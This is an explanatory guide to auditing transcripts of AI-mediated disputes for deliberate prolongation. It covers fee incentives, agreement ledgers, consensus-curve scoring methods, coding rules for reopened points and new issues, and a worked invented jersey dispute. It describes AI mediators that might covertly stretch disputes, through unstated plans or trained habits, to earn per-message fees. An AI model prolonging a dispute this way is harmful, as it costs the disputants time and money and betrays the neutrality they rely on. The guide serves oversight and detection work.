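# Detecting deliberate prolongation in transcripts of AI-mediated disputes

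## What deliberate prolongation is and what has to be shown

Mediation is a way of settling a dispute in which a third party, the mediator, helps the disputants reach their own agreement. Arbitration works more like a private court, in which the parties argue their cases and the arbitrator issues a binding decision, called the award. A mediator cannot impose terms and can only talk with the parties. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) draws on a list of thirteen kinds of intervention from a guide by Canada's Department of Justice, including encouraging the parties to exchange information, narrowing the issues, suggesting a break when talks reach an impasse, and proposing solutions.

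Companies and researchers now give this role to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. This raises a concern familiar from other paid professions, that anyone who earns money while a dispute lasts may have a reason to prolong it. The clearest example is an AI mediator whose operator charges by the message. A reviewer who suspects deliberate delay will often have little evidence beyond the transcript, where such delay can look much like slow, honest work. Several moves on the Canadian list add messages even when a good mediator makes them.

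### Limits, offers and private sessions

A mediator may also meet with one side alone, in a confidential session called a caucus. People admit things there that they would not admit in front of the other side, especially the worst terms they would accept rather than have no agreement. Those terms are the party's reservation value. If a seller would take anything above $300 and a buyer would pay anything below $400, every price between $300 and $400 leaves both better off than no deal. That range is their zone of possible agreement. If the buyer's limit were $250, there would be no zone, and no mediator could produce a deal unless one side's limit changed.

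Public offers are a poor guide to these limits. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes a lease dispute in which a landlord wanted $550,000 and the other side refused to pay more than $120,000. They settled at $270,000, so the refusal was a bargaining position and the zone existed despite it. The mediator, Myer Sankary, had asked ChatGPT for a settlement figure, kept its answer of $275,000 to himself, and had both sides agree to accept it unseen if their talks failed. Neither side much wanted a chatbot to decide the matter, so they went back to bargaining, and the dispute moved faster because the mediator had withheld the figure.

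The episode also shows how much a mediator controls. When a party stalls, its opponent can usually guess why, and can set a deadline or leave. A mediator chooses what the parties discuss next and carries information between them, and they trust it to be neutral. A proposal to go over the delivery dates again therefore sounds thorough when a mediator makes it, even though it would sound like obstruction from an opponent.

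Private channels widen the gap. Adri, an AI mediator from the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai, writes settlement proposals for each party to vote on. Each party can explain its vote in confidence, and the other side sees only the vote, according to LawSites' *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026). If both explanations showed that the parties would accept the same terms, only Adri and any human mediator watching through the provider's dashboard could detect it.

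### Three claims that need separate evidence

Deliberate prolongation is delay beyond what the dispute needed, which the mediator causes because delay serves a goal of the mediator or its operator. Showing it requires separate evidence of excess, causation and purpose, because evidence for one does little to support the others.

If a dispute took *T* party turns and needed *N*, its excess duration is *T* − *N*. A dispute that ran for 40 turns and needed 25 has an excess of 15. A party turn is one message by one disputant, and it is a more useful unit than clock time, which in an online dispute mostly reflects how often people check their messages. A reviewer can count *T* in the transcript but has to estimate *N*, which is hard to determine, by some stated method. In a dispute with no zone of possible agreement, *N* is the number of turns it takes to find out that there is nothing to agree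 on.

The causal claim is that the same parties would have finished sooner with a different, competent mediator. The claim about purpose concerns why this mediator acted as it did, and adding it turns a complaint about quality into an accusation.

The claims about excess and causation can both be true of an unskilled mediator who has no intention of prolonging the dispute. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had novices recruited online mediate a staged dispute over a basketball jersey. One novice told the disputants that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises", which is true of nearly every negotiation and too general to help. A mediator who writes like that can add many turns to a dispute. These novices had nothing to gain from prolonging it, since they earned a bonus only if the parties agreed.

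When a party stalls, the dispute may take more turns than it should through no fault of the mediator. For example, a tenant who lives rent-free while the talks continue might ask for the lease, then for a clearer copy, then for time to read it. Any mediator would have faced those requests. Fault is harder to judge if the mediator recognises the stalling and lets it continue, because that requires a comparison with what a competent mediator would have done at that point.

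The purpose can also be present without any delay. An operator might tell the model in its standing instructions to keep people talking for as long as possible, and the parties might still settle within a few messages. The instruction would be strong evidence of intent, even though it delayed no one.

Instructions of this kind can have a legitimate purpose. Of the 164 disputes in Hale and Gratch's experiment, 87 ended with somebody walking away, and an operator may reasonably want its mediator to keep people negotiating while a deal is still possible. A British chatbot called Molly urges parties who are far apart to "keep going" and closer ones to "make another bid", as Legal Futures reports in *Mediation platform offers warring parties £25 chatbot service*. Each party pays Molly's operator a flat £25, so the operator seems to gain nothing from an extra round. The same words would deserve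 closer scrutiny if the operator charged per message.

### What "deliberate" can mean for an AI system

A human mediator prolongs a dispute deliberately if, roughly speaking, she means to. "Deliberate" needs a more exact definition when applied to a language model, and there are at least three possible ones.

The most demanding standard requires a stated plan. Many current models write working notes before they answer. If a mediator writes in its notes that the parties are close to agreement and that another round of questions will delay the settlement, there is little doubt that the prolongation was deliberate. But operators rarely show these notes to the parties, and a transcript will not normally contain them. Notes that mention no such plan would not clear the mediator either, since a model can act on a consideration that it never writes down.

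A second sense of deliberate prolongation depends only on behaviour. A mediator prolongs a dispute deliberately if it delays more when it benefits from delay than when it does not, with the disputes otherwise the same. This definition requires no theory of what goes on inside the model. People judge one another in much the same way, as when passengers conclude that a taxi driver is deliberately taking the long way because he does so only when the meter is running.

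Training can also leave a model with a habit of prolonging disputes. Suppose a developer rewarded a model for long conversations, and the model now asks one more question in every dispute, regardless of who pays or how. A comparison of payoffs would miss this habit because it doesn't vary with the payoff. The definition covers the habit if the developer rewarded length because length earned money, since the delay then exists because it served an operator's goal. It does not cover a habit that is a by-product of something else.

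Language models can prolong a conversation without doing so deliberately. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) had to impose explicit stopping rules in *SoCRATES*, a test of AI mediators on simulated disputants, because language models lack a natural stopping point and will otherwise keep talking after an agreement or repeat themselves. These models were playing the parties and had no financial incentive to prolong the dispute.

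An outside reviewer can test for deliberate prolongation in the behavioural sense, but can test for a stated plan only if the operator hands over the model's working notes. For trained habits, the reviewer can show that a mediator is slow everywhere, but needs the developer's training records to learn why.

### AI mediation in 2026

Most of what is known about AI mediators comes from research systems, and most of those have never handled a real dispute. Early studies judged single messages. Tan and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes, had people and the model GPT-4o each draft an intervention, and found that blind evaluators rated the model's message at least as good as the human one in 84% of cases. None of the evaluators was an experienced mediator. *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that people preferred a GPT model's interventions to those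 of novices. Such ratings are of little use for detecting prolongation, which depends on the sequence of messages, because every message in a needlessly long mediation could be courteous, relevant and well written.

Later studies run whole disputes. Yun and colleagues built 40 scenarios from real conflicts, keeping only those that ended in impasse in all three trial runs without a mediator, and tested eight leading language models as mediators. The best closed about a third of the gap between where the unmediated parties ended up and full agreement. The scores measure how far the parties came to agree, how promptly the mediator reacted when agreement fell, and how much each intervention helped over the next five turns. None counts the turns taken to reach agreement, although a mediator that intervened uselessly would do badly on the third. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses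 972 real mediation cases and labels each utterance with the mediator's strategy and the parties' pattern of behaviour.

Hale and Gratch's experiment is the closest of these to a live test. A human seller faced an AI buyer, with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator used two OpenAI models from the GPT-5 family, one to decide after each message whether to intervene and the other to write the intervention. Talks broke down in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58.0% with a human mediator and 54.2% with none, differences that could easily be due to chance. The AI mediator did reduce negative emotion in the seller's messages, and it suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the novices. It also intervened slightly more often, 7.1 times per dispute compared with 6.2, but this is not evidence of delay because the study did not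 examine whether either kind of mediator made disputes longer.

Deployed tools are fewer and more modest. Most of them assist trained human mediators, according to the Program on Negotiation. Adri, an exception, interviews each side, writes the first proposal itself, and continues for up to 15 proposals over seven days at a base price of $299. Its founder recommends it for two-party disputes under $25,000. Molly collects financial offers from both sides and passes failed cases to a human mediator. It had completed one full mediation when Legal Futures wrote about it.

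The best-known AI product in the field is an arbitrator, not a mediator. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large arbitration provider, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that need only documents, and its *AI Arbitrator* page now lists commercial cases too. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) explains that the AAA built the model on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards and that both parties must opt in. The AI drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The AAA advertises resolution 20–25% faster than usual. Any evidence for that must be recent, because the tool had issued no awards as of March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. An arbitrator can delay too, but it works towards its own decision rather than an agreement between the parties, so the reviewer of a slow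 arbitration has no missed agreement to look for.

### Who could gain from delay

Pay is the obvious reason to prolong a dispute. Private family mediators in Britain charge by the hour, by the session or at a fixed fee, as the Family Mediation Council notes in *Providing Information to Clients about Costs* (2019). *Fee Arrangements and Negotiation* records the usual criticism that hourly pay gives plaintiffs' lawyers an incentive to delay. This criticism applies to mediators only by analogy, because lawyers represent one side and mediators do not, but mediators paid by the hour also earn more when a case takes longer. The operator of an AI service that charged by the message would have a stronger incentive, because an extra message costs very little to produce.

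Success fees can also produce prolongation, though in different disputes from hourly pay. Hale and Gratch's novices worked for such a fee, with a bonus for agreement and none for a walk-away. A mediator paid that way has an incentive to reach a settlement where one is possible. Where there is no zone of possible agreement, it has an incentive to keep the talks going, because ending them forfeits the bonus. California's courts forbid these fees under *Rule 3.859. Compensation and gifts* (2026), which says a mediator's fee must not depend on the outcome.

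Adri and Molly both charge flat fees, which remove the direct reward for delay but may also leave a mediator with little reason to try. In Above the Law's *Are High-Priced Mediators Worth the Money?* (2023), a lawyer suspected that an expensive human mediator had little reason to try because the parties had paid up front. That would be neglect, not prolongation, even if the parties waited just as long.

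An operator's other interests can matter more than its pricing. It may treat more messages or more time on the platform as success and tune its model to increase them. It may also depend on one side for repeat business. Molly's co-founder saw an opportunity in organisations with many cases, such as insurers, and an insurer that owes money benefits from paying later. Nothing suggests that Molly's operator has ever prolonged a dispute to benefit a client.

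No published study appears to have tested an AI mediator for deliberate prolongation, and none of the work described here documents a case. The closest is the lawyer's suspicion about his human mediator. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because hardly anyone seems to have looked, and mediation is confidential enough that a victim might never find out. A reviewer therefore has to borrow methods from bargaining theory, labour law and audits of other services, and nobody has yet shown that these methods work on an AI mediator.

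## Preparing the transcript and tracking agreement issue by issue

A saved chat is rarely the whole record of a mediation. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the system gave mediators the parties' stated preferences, which showed how much each party cared about each issue. The parties could settle or walk away only through a menu that became available after they had exchanged eight messages, so no dispute could end sooner, whatever the mediator did. Someone who read only the chat would not know about the preferences or the menu.

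### What the record has to contain

| Part of the record | What a reviewer cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Joint messages, complete and in order | Count party turns or track agreement |
| Private sessions, and anything else the mediator was shown | Tell whether the mediator knew that a deal was available |
| The mediator's instructions and the platform's rules | Separate the mediator's choices from its operator's |
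| The mediator's reasoning, if logged | Look for a stated plan |
| Time stamps | Place private messages among the joint ones, and tell slow replies from extra turns |
| Fee terms | Work out who gained from delay |
| Turns on which the mediator chose silence | Judge whether it stayed quiet when it could have helped |

Whether a message is suspicious can depend on the mediator's instructions. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests AI mediators in simulated negotiations. Its general instructions tell the mediator to check that the parties have discussed every key issue and to remind them of any they have missed. A mediator that brought up a neglected issue late in a dispute would be following these instructions. The instructions for a more sophisticated version suggest speaking every five to seven turns, which could produce needless interruptions.

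Reviewers need to know the exact fee terms. Hale and Gratch's human mediators earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 for an agreement, and the amount rose with the share of the possible joint benefit that the deal captured. Someone on those terms has a reason to continue past the first acceptable deal in search of a better one. A reviewer who knew only that there was a bonus for agreement would miss that reason.

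Operators are least likely to hand over records of a mediator's decisions not to speak, since these decisions don't appear in the chat. But the system may still have recorded them. In Hale and Gratch's system, a model rated the need for the AI mediator to speak from 1 to 10 each time, and the mediator sent a message only if the rating was above 7. Yun and colleagues had their mediators write a short reason for each decision, whether or not they spoke. These mediators spoke on between 15% and 32% of party turns, so most of their decisions were to stay silent.

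A badly timed silence is still weak evidence of delay. *CC-Mediation* (2026), which tests language models on cross-cultural conflicts, found them right about when to intervene on less than 33% of turns. The study attributes this to a built-in preference for certain positions in the conversation, regardless of whether the parties need help.

A reviewer needs the original messages rather than summaries or reconstructions. Privacy rules keep most real mediation transcripts from researchers, so Wei and colleagues took their cases from 15 published books and used an automated process to rebuild them as dialogues. These average about 18 utterances, half of them the mediator's. They are useful for studying strategy but unsuitable for measuring delay, because the books or the rebuilding may have left out the repetitive messages needed to measure it. When an operator supplies the record, the reviewer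 should also check the joint messages against the parties' own copies, since the operator may be the one under suspicion.

### An invented dispute

In this section's example, a buyer who paid $120 for a basketball jersey says the wrong one arrived. She wants a refund and an apology, and the seller refuses both. Each has posted a hostile review of the other and wants the other's review taken down. These issues come from the role-play used for *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of thousands of disputes with participants from over 75 countries. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) explains that the role-play gives the two sides different accounts of what the seller advertised, so they argue about the facts as well as the money. The amounts and turn numbers below are made up.

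The buyer writes the odd-numbered turns and the seller writes the even ones. The numbering covers joint messages only, and each mediator message takes the number of the party turn it follows. In private sessions, the buyer tells the mediator she would accept $60, and the seller says he would pay $80. The mediator knows both figures by turn 10, when the buyer is publicly asking for $100 and the seller is offering $40.

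At turn 14 the seller accepts the buyer's proposal that both reviews come down on the same day. The buyer gives up on the apology, and the seller confirms at turn 16 that neither owes one. Only the refund is left. But after turn 18 the mediator asks who will pay to send the jersey back, and at turn 24 the seller agrees to cover the $8 postage. After turn 26 the mediator asks whether both parties are still comfortable with the arrangement for the reviews. The buyer now wants the seller to remove his review first, and they don't agree again to remove both on the same day until turn 32. They return to the refund and settle on $70 at turn 40. With the postage, the seller pays $78, still within his limit.

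A careful mediator might have asked both questions, so this sequence proves nothing yet.

### Building the ledger

The ledger is a running list of what each party wants on each issue and what both have accepted. To identify the issues, the reviewer first lists every claim the parties make, including claims nobody mentions again, because leaving out part of the dispute can make a mediation short. Some choices about how to divide the issues are arbitrary. Hale and Gratch treat the two reviews as separate issues, but here they form one, because the parties trade one withdrawal for the other. The reviewer should settle the division before scoring anything, since it affects the results.

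The next task is to label what each party message does. Mannekote, Dorr and Boyer (2023) use four labels in *Agreement Tracking for Multi-Issue Negotiation Dialogues*: offer, accept, reject and other. Their method keeps a list of each side's open offers. When the other side accepts one, its terms move to the list of agreements. In one of their job negotiations, an employer asks whether a salary of $60,000 or $90,000 would do, and the candidate says $90,000 sounds good, which settles the salary. Acceptance can be partial, as when an employer agrees to an eight-hour day but not to the 20% pension requested with it.

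Two additions make this suitable for detecting delay. The first is a note of any condition attached to an acceptance. "Fine on the reviews, if we sort out the money" settles the reviews, but the ledger should show that the acceptance depends on a full agreement. The second is a label for withdrawing an acceptance. Mannekote and colleagues' rule only adds agreements, so it cannot show that a party has gone back on one.

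The mediator's moves need separate entries from changes in the parties' positions. In the example, the mediator raises the reviews after turn 26, but the agreement on them breaks down at turn 27, when the buyer asks for something new. If she had replied that she was happy with the existing terms, the mediator would have returned to a settled issue without undoing the agreement.

The ledger for the example follows. The figures under each issue rate agreement from 1 (none) to 5 (complete), and the last two columns give the average on a scale from 0 to 1.

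| Turn | Event | Refund | Reviews | Apology | Postage | Original issues | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Seller rejects buyer's demands | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | Buyer asks $100, seller offers $40; mediator knows both limits | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 14 | Both reviews to come down the same day | 2 | 5 | 1 | – | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 16 | No apology | 2 | 5 | 5 | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |
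| 18 | *Mediator raises return postage* | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 24 | Seller to pay postage | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 26 | *Mediator returns to the reviews* | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 27 | Buyer wants seller's review down first | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 32 | Same terms on reviews as at turn 14 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 36 | Buyer asks $85, seller offers $55 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
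| 40 | Refund of $70; dispute ends | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### From the ledger to a consensus curve

Plotting the last two columns against turns gives consensus curves. An issue with rating *r* scores (*r* − 1)/4, and the curve shows the average score over all issues. At turn 16, the original three issues score 0.25, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. The method follows Yun and colleagues, who also convert 1-to-5 ratings into scores between 0 and 1 and average them.

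New issues distort the average. When the mediator brings up postage, the curve for all issues falls from 0.75 to 0.56, although neither party has changed position. When the parties settle it, the curve rises to 0.81, higher than before. A mediator could therefore seem to make progress by raising trivial questions and helping to answer them. The curve for the original issues stays flat throughout, which is a good reason to keep both curves.

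Reading all of a service's transcripts by hand would take too long, so a reviewer may want a language model to score them. The two existing methods both start from a fixed list of topics, and someone would have to add return postage to it.

Liu and colleagues' method, ProMediate, uses GPT-4.1 to extract the speaker's attitude to each topic after every turn. If the speaker doesn't mention a topic, their previous attitude carries over. The model then scores how far each pair of parties agrees on every topic, including those nobody has just discussed. Each score is the average of five components: shared goals, common understanding, agreement on terms, cooperative tone and a shared way of making decisions.

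SoCRATES, Yun and colleagues' method, takes one topic at a time. A language model reads the finished conversation, finds the turns where the parties discuss that topic or change position on it, and gives a rating from 1 to 5 at each. All other turns keep the previous rating. The model also records each party's stance and a brief reason, so the output is close to a ledger, and a person can check it against the messages.

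ProMediate comes with three measures that look useful for detecting delay, though Liu and colleagues designed them to judge how well a mediation went.

*Consensus change* is average agreement over the last ten turns minus average agreement over the first ten. In the example, it is 0.78 on the original issues. If the same parties had agreed on $70 at turn 20 instead, with everything up to turn 16 unchanged, this quicker mediation would have scored only 0.50, because its last ten turns would have included the period before the parties settled the reviews and the apology. This matters less in Liu and colleagues' own simulations, where they set the number of turns according to the number of issues and parties.

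*Topic-level efficiency* is the change in agreement on a topic divided by the number of turns that mention it. It is the most useful of the three measures here. If the reviews come up in six turns before the parties first settle them and in six more after the mediator reopens them, efficiency on the reviews falls by half. It would fall by the same amount if the buyer had reopened them herself, so the measure can be used to find wasted turns but not to determine why they were wasted.

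*Mediator effectiveness* compares the trend in agreement on a topic over the five turns after an intervention with the trend over the five turns before. It misses the reopening in the example because agreement on the reviews is flat at 5 before the mediator's question and flat at 3 for the five turns after it, so both slopes are zero. SoCRATES has a similar measure that compares levels instead of slopes. It gives the question a score of −67, where 100 would mean closing the whole remaining gap. That score depends on when agreement is measured. One turn later, the parties have agreed again and the score would be zero.

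### How well the scores match human judgement

Yun and colleagues compared both methods with human ratings of 1,844 short exchanges from 144 simulated mediations. Across all exchanges, SoCRATES's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.82 and ProMediate's at 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the final exchange of each dispute, the figures were 0.80 and 0.43. SoCRATES kept most of its lead when a different language model did the scoring. ProMediate's curve also swung widely between neighbouring exchanges, which Yun and colleagues attribute to its scoring of inactive topics.

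The comparison is somewhat biased towards SoCRATES. The "experts" were two graduate students, supervised by a researcher with academic training in negotiation, and they agreed closely with each other. But they followed SoCRATES's own rule that an issue keeps its old score until somebody mentions it again, so a method that scores every issue afresh was likely to match them less well. SoCRATES's lead is large enough that it is probably still the better starting point.

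A reviewer looking for delay also needs to know exactly when agreement rose or fell, but the evidence on timing is more limited. The students rated back-and-forth exchanges, not single turns. When Yun and colleagues changed the scoring model, the results for how promptly mediators responded to a fall in agreement matched only weakly, with a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.79 for the overall gain in consensus. They attribute this to the models choosing different turns as relevant. A model that reads the whole conversation first may also judge the earlier turns differently because it knows how the dispute ended.

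Liu and colleagues had students check 200 of the attitudes ProMediate had extracted. The students judged 83.5% correct and 11% wrong, and were unsure about the other 5.5%. They also compared pairs of excerpts from the same negotiation, and in 91% of cases they agreed with ProMediate about which showed more consensus. Comparing two excerpts is much easier than scoring each exchange, so this result is compatible with the low correlation that Yun and colleagues found.

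### False reopenings and missed agreements

An 11% error rate may be tolerable for judging whether a negotiation went well overall, but it is more serious when a single mistake can look like misconduct.

Suppose that at turn 20, while discussing postage, the seller calls the buyer's review a disgrace but is still willing to remove his own if she removes hers. If the model records that he objects to the arrangement, the rating for the reviews drops from 5 to perhaps 3. Both methods carry old values forward, so the rating stays there until the reviews come up again. When the model reads a later message correctly, the rating returns to 5. The ledger then falsely shows that a settled point reopened shortly after the mediator introduced a new issue, and that the parties had to settle it again.

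In the example, the same mistake would favor the mediator. Agreement on the reviews would appear to have broken down at turn 20, so the mediator's question after turn 26 would look like an attempt to resolve an open disagreement.

ProMediate can also produce this error in other ways. Tone makes up a fifth of its score, so an irritable remark about terms that both sides still accept can lower their agreement score on that topic by up to 0.2. Its scoring instructions also require a zero whenever one party's recorded attitude is blank, so a failed extraction can look like total disagreement. A model may also mistake new wording for a new proposal, for example if the parties have agreed to remove the reviews "the same day" and one of them later writes "both gone by Friday".

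The chance of a mistake grows as the conversation goes on. If each extraction has an 11% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a settled point that comes up five more times has about a 44% chance of being extracted wrongly at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real errors probably cluster and many would not affect the agreement. Still, long transcripts will tend to contain more false reopenings, and these are also the transcripts people tend to suspect.

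Missed agreements cause the opposite problem. If the model misses the seller's acceptance at turn 14, the reviews seem to remain open until turn 32, and the mediator's return to them looks like ordinary work on an unresolved issue. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that most of their system's errors were of this kind. Their best model got the full set of agreements right on 56% of turns. The models were small and already a few years old in 2023, and newer ones may well do better. But their simple rule was right on only 50% of turns, even though they gave it the correct label and terms for every message, so it didn't have to interpret any language.

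The model's output is therefore best used as an index to the transcript. For every apparent reopening, a person should find the message where both sides first accepted the terms and the later message where one of them asked for something different. If the later message doesn't exist, they should remove the entry from the ledger. They should also look for earlier acceptances whenever the mediator returns to an issue the ledger lists as open.

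## Coding new issues, reopened points and repeated questions

The ledger shows that the mediator may have lengthened the jersey dispute twice, by bringing up return postage after turn 18 and by going back to the reviews after turn 26. Both moves are markers. A marker is a move visible in the transcript that is more likely if the mediator is prolonging the dispute, but it does not prove that the mediator is doing so. A third marker, asking again for something the mediator already knows, does not occur in the example.

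Good mediators also raise new issues, reopen points and repeat questions, so a reviewer needs rules for recording each move before deciding what it means. No published codebook appears to cover these moves. The rules below are a proposal, and nobody has tested them on an AI mediator.

| Marker | Code it when | Honest reason | Evidence that points towards delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New issue | The mediator asks about an issue, or proposes terms on it, when no party has raised it jointly or in private | The issue makes a trade possible, or the deal would fail without it | The mediator could have raised it earlier, and agreement on the original issues does not improve |
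| Reopened point | The mediator invites the parties to discuss terms that both have accepted | A linked term has changed, or a party has shown doubts | Nothing relevant changed first, and the parties return to the same terms |
| Repeated question | The mediator asks a party for information which that party has already given it | The first answer was vague, out of date or contradicted | The first answer was clear, and the mediator makes no use of the second |

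For every coded move, the reviewer records who first raised the matter, whether new facts preceded it, whether the terms changed and how the consensus curve changed afterwards. The first two deserve more weight because they describe the information available to the mediator when it wrote the message. The other two depend on hindsight, and a sensible question can turn out to have been unnecessary.

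Coders need rules for some moves before they start. If the mediator asks whether the parties are still happy with terms they have accepted, the coder records a reopened point and does not also count a repeated question. A summary that lists the accepted terms without inviting a response gets no code, and neither does a move that a party asked for, even if the party asked in a private session.

The coder should also copy out the mediator's exact words, because a single strategy label can cover very different utterances, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*. "Shall I note the reviews as agreed?" and "Are you sure you're happy with the reviews?" both return to a settled point, but the second is much more likely to unsettle it.

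### When a new issue helps

The best argument for adding issues, from bargaining theory, is that an added issue can create or enlarge a zone of possible agreement. Sebenius (1983) showed this in *Negotiation arithmetic*, using international negotiations.

In another version of the jersey dispute, the buyer will accept no less than $85 and the seller will pay no more than $80, so no refund alone would satisfy both. The mediator then asks whether the seller could also send the jersey she originally ordered, which is worth $40 to her and would cost him $15. She would then accept a refund of $45 or more, and he would pay up to $65. If the mediator had kept to the issues the parties listed, they could not have settled.

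The trade benefits both sides because the jersey is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. Return postage creates no such gain because the buyer saves only what the seller pays.

Sebenius found that new issues can also shrink or destroy a zone of possible agreement, or let one side use its power to gain at the other's expense. In the original example, the buyer would take $60 and the seller would pay $80, which leaves a zone of $20. If neither had postage in mind when they named those limits, the $8 cost reduces the zone to $12, and a cost of $25 would eliminate it. The mediator might still be right to ask about postage. If the jersey has to go back, the parties will discover the cost eventually, and it is better to do so before they settle than to fall out again a week later.

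The reviewer has to judge whether a new issue could have enabled a trade or protected the deal, given what the mediator knew at the time. If the issue was foreseeable from the first message but the mediator raised it only when the parties had almost finished, the delay also needs an explanation.

One innocent explanation is that the mediator prefers to take issues in small groups. In contract talks that the D.C. Circuit (2024) later reviewed, a company's negotiator said the parties would make more progress that way, while the union's negotiator replied that good faith required a complete counterproposal. Negotiators can disagree about this, so a mediator's choice of order is weak evidence of deliberate prolongation. The mediator may also be following instructions, like those in ProMediate, to check for neglected issues. In that case, the reviewer should ask why the operator wrote those instructions.

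### When a settled point should be reopened

People often accept terms on one issue because of what they expect on another. If the seller agreed to take down his review on the understanding that the refund would be small, a larger refund is a good reason to ask him again. The ledger records such conditions, so the reviewer can check whether the linked term changed before the mediator reopened the first issue.

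The parties may also have their own rules for when a point is settled. In the same contract talks, the company proposed that no issue would count as agreed until the parties had signed a tentative agreement, according to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which hears US complaints about bargaining between employers and unions. Under such a rule, an informal "fine by me" at turn 14 would not settle the point. The coder should still mark it as settled, because both parties had accepted the same terms, but should note the rule as a possible reason for returning to it.

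Another useful clue is whether the mediator gave a reason for reopening a point. In *San Antonio Machine Supply Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board*, a trial examiner found that a company had bargained in bad faith by repudiating agreements and changing its position abruptly "without any announced reason". A mediator that writes "now that the refund has gone up, are you both still happy about the reviews?" has given a reason that the reviewer can check against the ledger, which would show if the reason was invented.

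A language model may also lose track of what was said earlier. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models divide a shared pool of resources, with up to five messages each before every decision. Each model could find the best division when it worked alone with full information, but even pairs with fully compatible goals reached the best joint result in only about 70% of rounds, partly because they lost track of commitments from earlier turns. The models were negotiating for themselves, so the result applies to mediators only by analogy, but a mediator with the same weakness would reopen points and repeat questions without intending to delay.

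A mediator that has forgotten the agreement about the reviews will probably ask what the parties want to do about them, as though the matter were open. If it describes the accepted terms correctly and then asks about them anyway, forgetting is a poor explanation for the question.

### Coding the jersey dispute

| | Return postage, turns 18–24 | Reviews, turns 26–32 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | New issue | Reopened point |
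| Who raised it first | The mediator | The parties; the mediator brought it back |
| New facts beforehand | None; the question was foreseeable once the buyer asked for a refund | None; the parties had dropped the apology and settled postage, but had tied neither to the reviews |
| Change in terms | The seller takes on $8 | None; same-day removal at turn 14 and again at turn 32 |
| Curve for the original issues | Flat at 0.75 | Falls from 0.75 to 0.58, then returns to 0.75 |
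| Party turns used | 6 | 6 |

The postage question is weak evidence of deliberate prolongation, because somebody had to pay the postage, the parties had overlooked it, and the answer became part of the deal. A critic could fairly say that the mediator should have raised postage earlier, as part of the refund, instead of holding a separate discussion about $8, but that criticism concerns only the mediator's skill.

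The return to the reviews looks more suspicious. Nothing had happened to put the arrangement in doubt, and the parties spent six turns getting back to the terms they already had. The mediator asked whether they were still comfortable with "the arrangement", so it had evidently registered that there was one. The refund was still open at turn 26, so it was too early for the check of the whole deal that mediators make before closing.

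But the new demand came from the buyer, who may have been unhappy with the arrangement all along. If so, the question brought out an objection that could have wrecked the settlement later. The parties ended up with the same terms, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people sometimes need to reconsider an agreement before they can accept it.

Together the two episodes took 12 of the 40 party turns. The parties may have needed some of those turns anyway, so this count does not measure excess duration.

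### Repeated questions and the Stalling Index

The third marker would apply if the mediator had asked the buyer after turn 32 what she paid for the jersey. She had said $120 at the start, and that answer was clear and could not have changed. A question about her lowest acceptable refund would be different, because people's limits change during a negotiation and a mediator may need to check them again. Asking the seller a question that only the buyer has answered is not repetition.

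A reviewer with many transcripts will want software to find the repetition. *Dialogue Telemetry* (Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo, 2026) offers a measure, the Stalling Index, designed for automated interviews with witnesses in search-and-rescue operations. The interviewer has a fixed list of topics, such as the missing person's location and medical needs. After each answer, a person or a model scores how much it added to what is known about the topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index rises when the interviewer keeps asking about a topic and the answers are similar and add little new information.

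The formula is a weighted average of two parts:

Stalling Index = *β* × *R* + (1 − *β*) × *S*

*R* measures repetition. It equals (*n* − 1)/3 × *D*, where *n* is the number of times the most frequent topic came up in the last three exchanges. An exchange is one question and its answer.

*S* measures similarity. It is the average of (1 + *c*)/2 × *D* over every topic that came up at least twice in those three exchanges, or zero if no topic did. *c* compares the meaning of what the witness has said about the topic so far with what the witness had said by the previous question on it. Software makes this comparison by turning the answers into lists of numbers called embeddings, and *c* is close to 1 when the two meanings are nearly the same.

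*D* reduces both parts when a question was productive. It equals 1 − 5*g*, or zero if that is negative, where *g* is the latest gain in information. A gain of 0.2 or more therefore brings the corresponding part to zero. The weight *β* is 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the kind of embedding, and an index above 0.20 counts as stalling.

If an interviewer asks about location twice in three exchanges, with a similarity of 0.9 and a gain of only 0.02, then *D* is 0.9, *R* is 0.30 and *S* is about 0.86. With equal weights, the index is 0.58, well over the threshold. This calculation leaves out the scaling adjustments that Panagopoulos and colleagues apply.

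The similarity part has less effect than it seems to because it compares running totals, and the later total includes the earlier answer. Even two unrelated answers therefore look fairly alike. Without the adjustments, (1 + *c*)/2 would be about 0.85 for two unrelated answers and 1 for identical ones. In practice, the gain score determines the result in most cases. With equal weights, a second question on a topic within three exchanges is flagged unless its gain is roughly 0.14 or more. If the person or model scoring the answers is harsh, much ordinary questioning will count as stalling.

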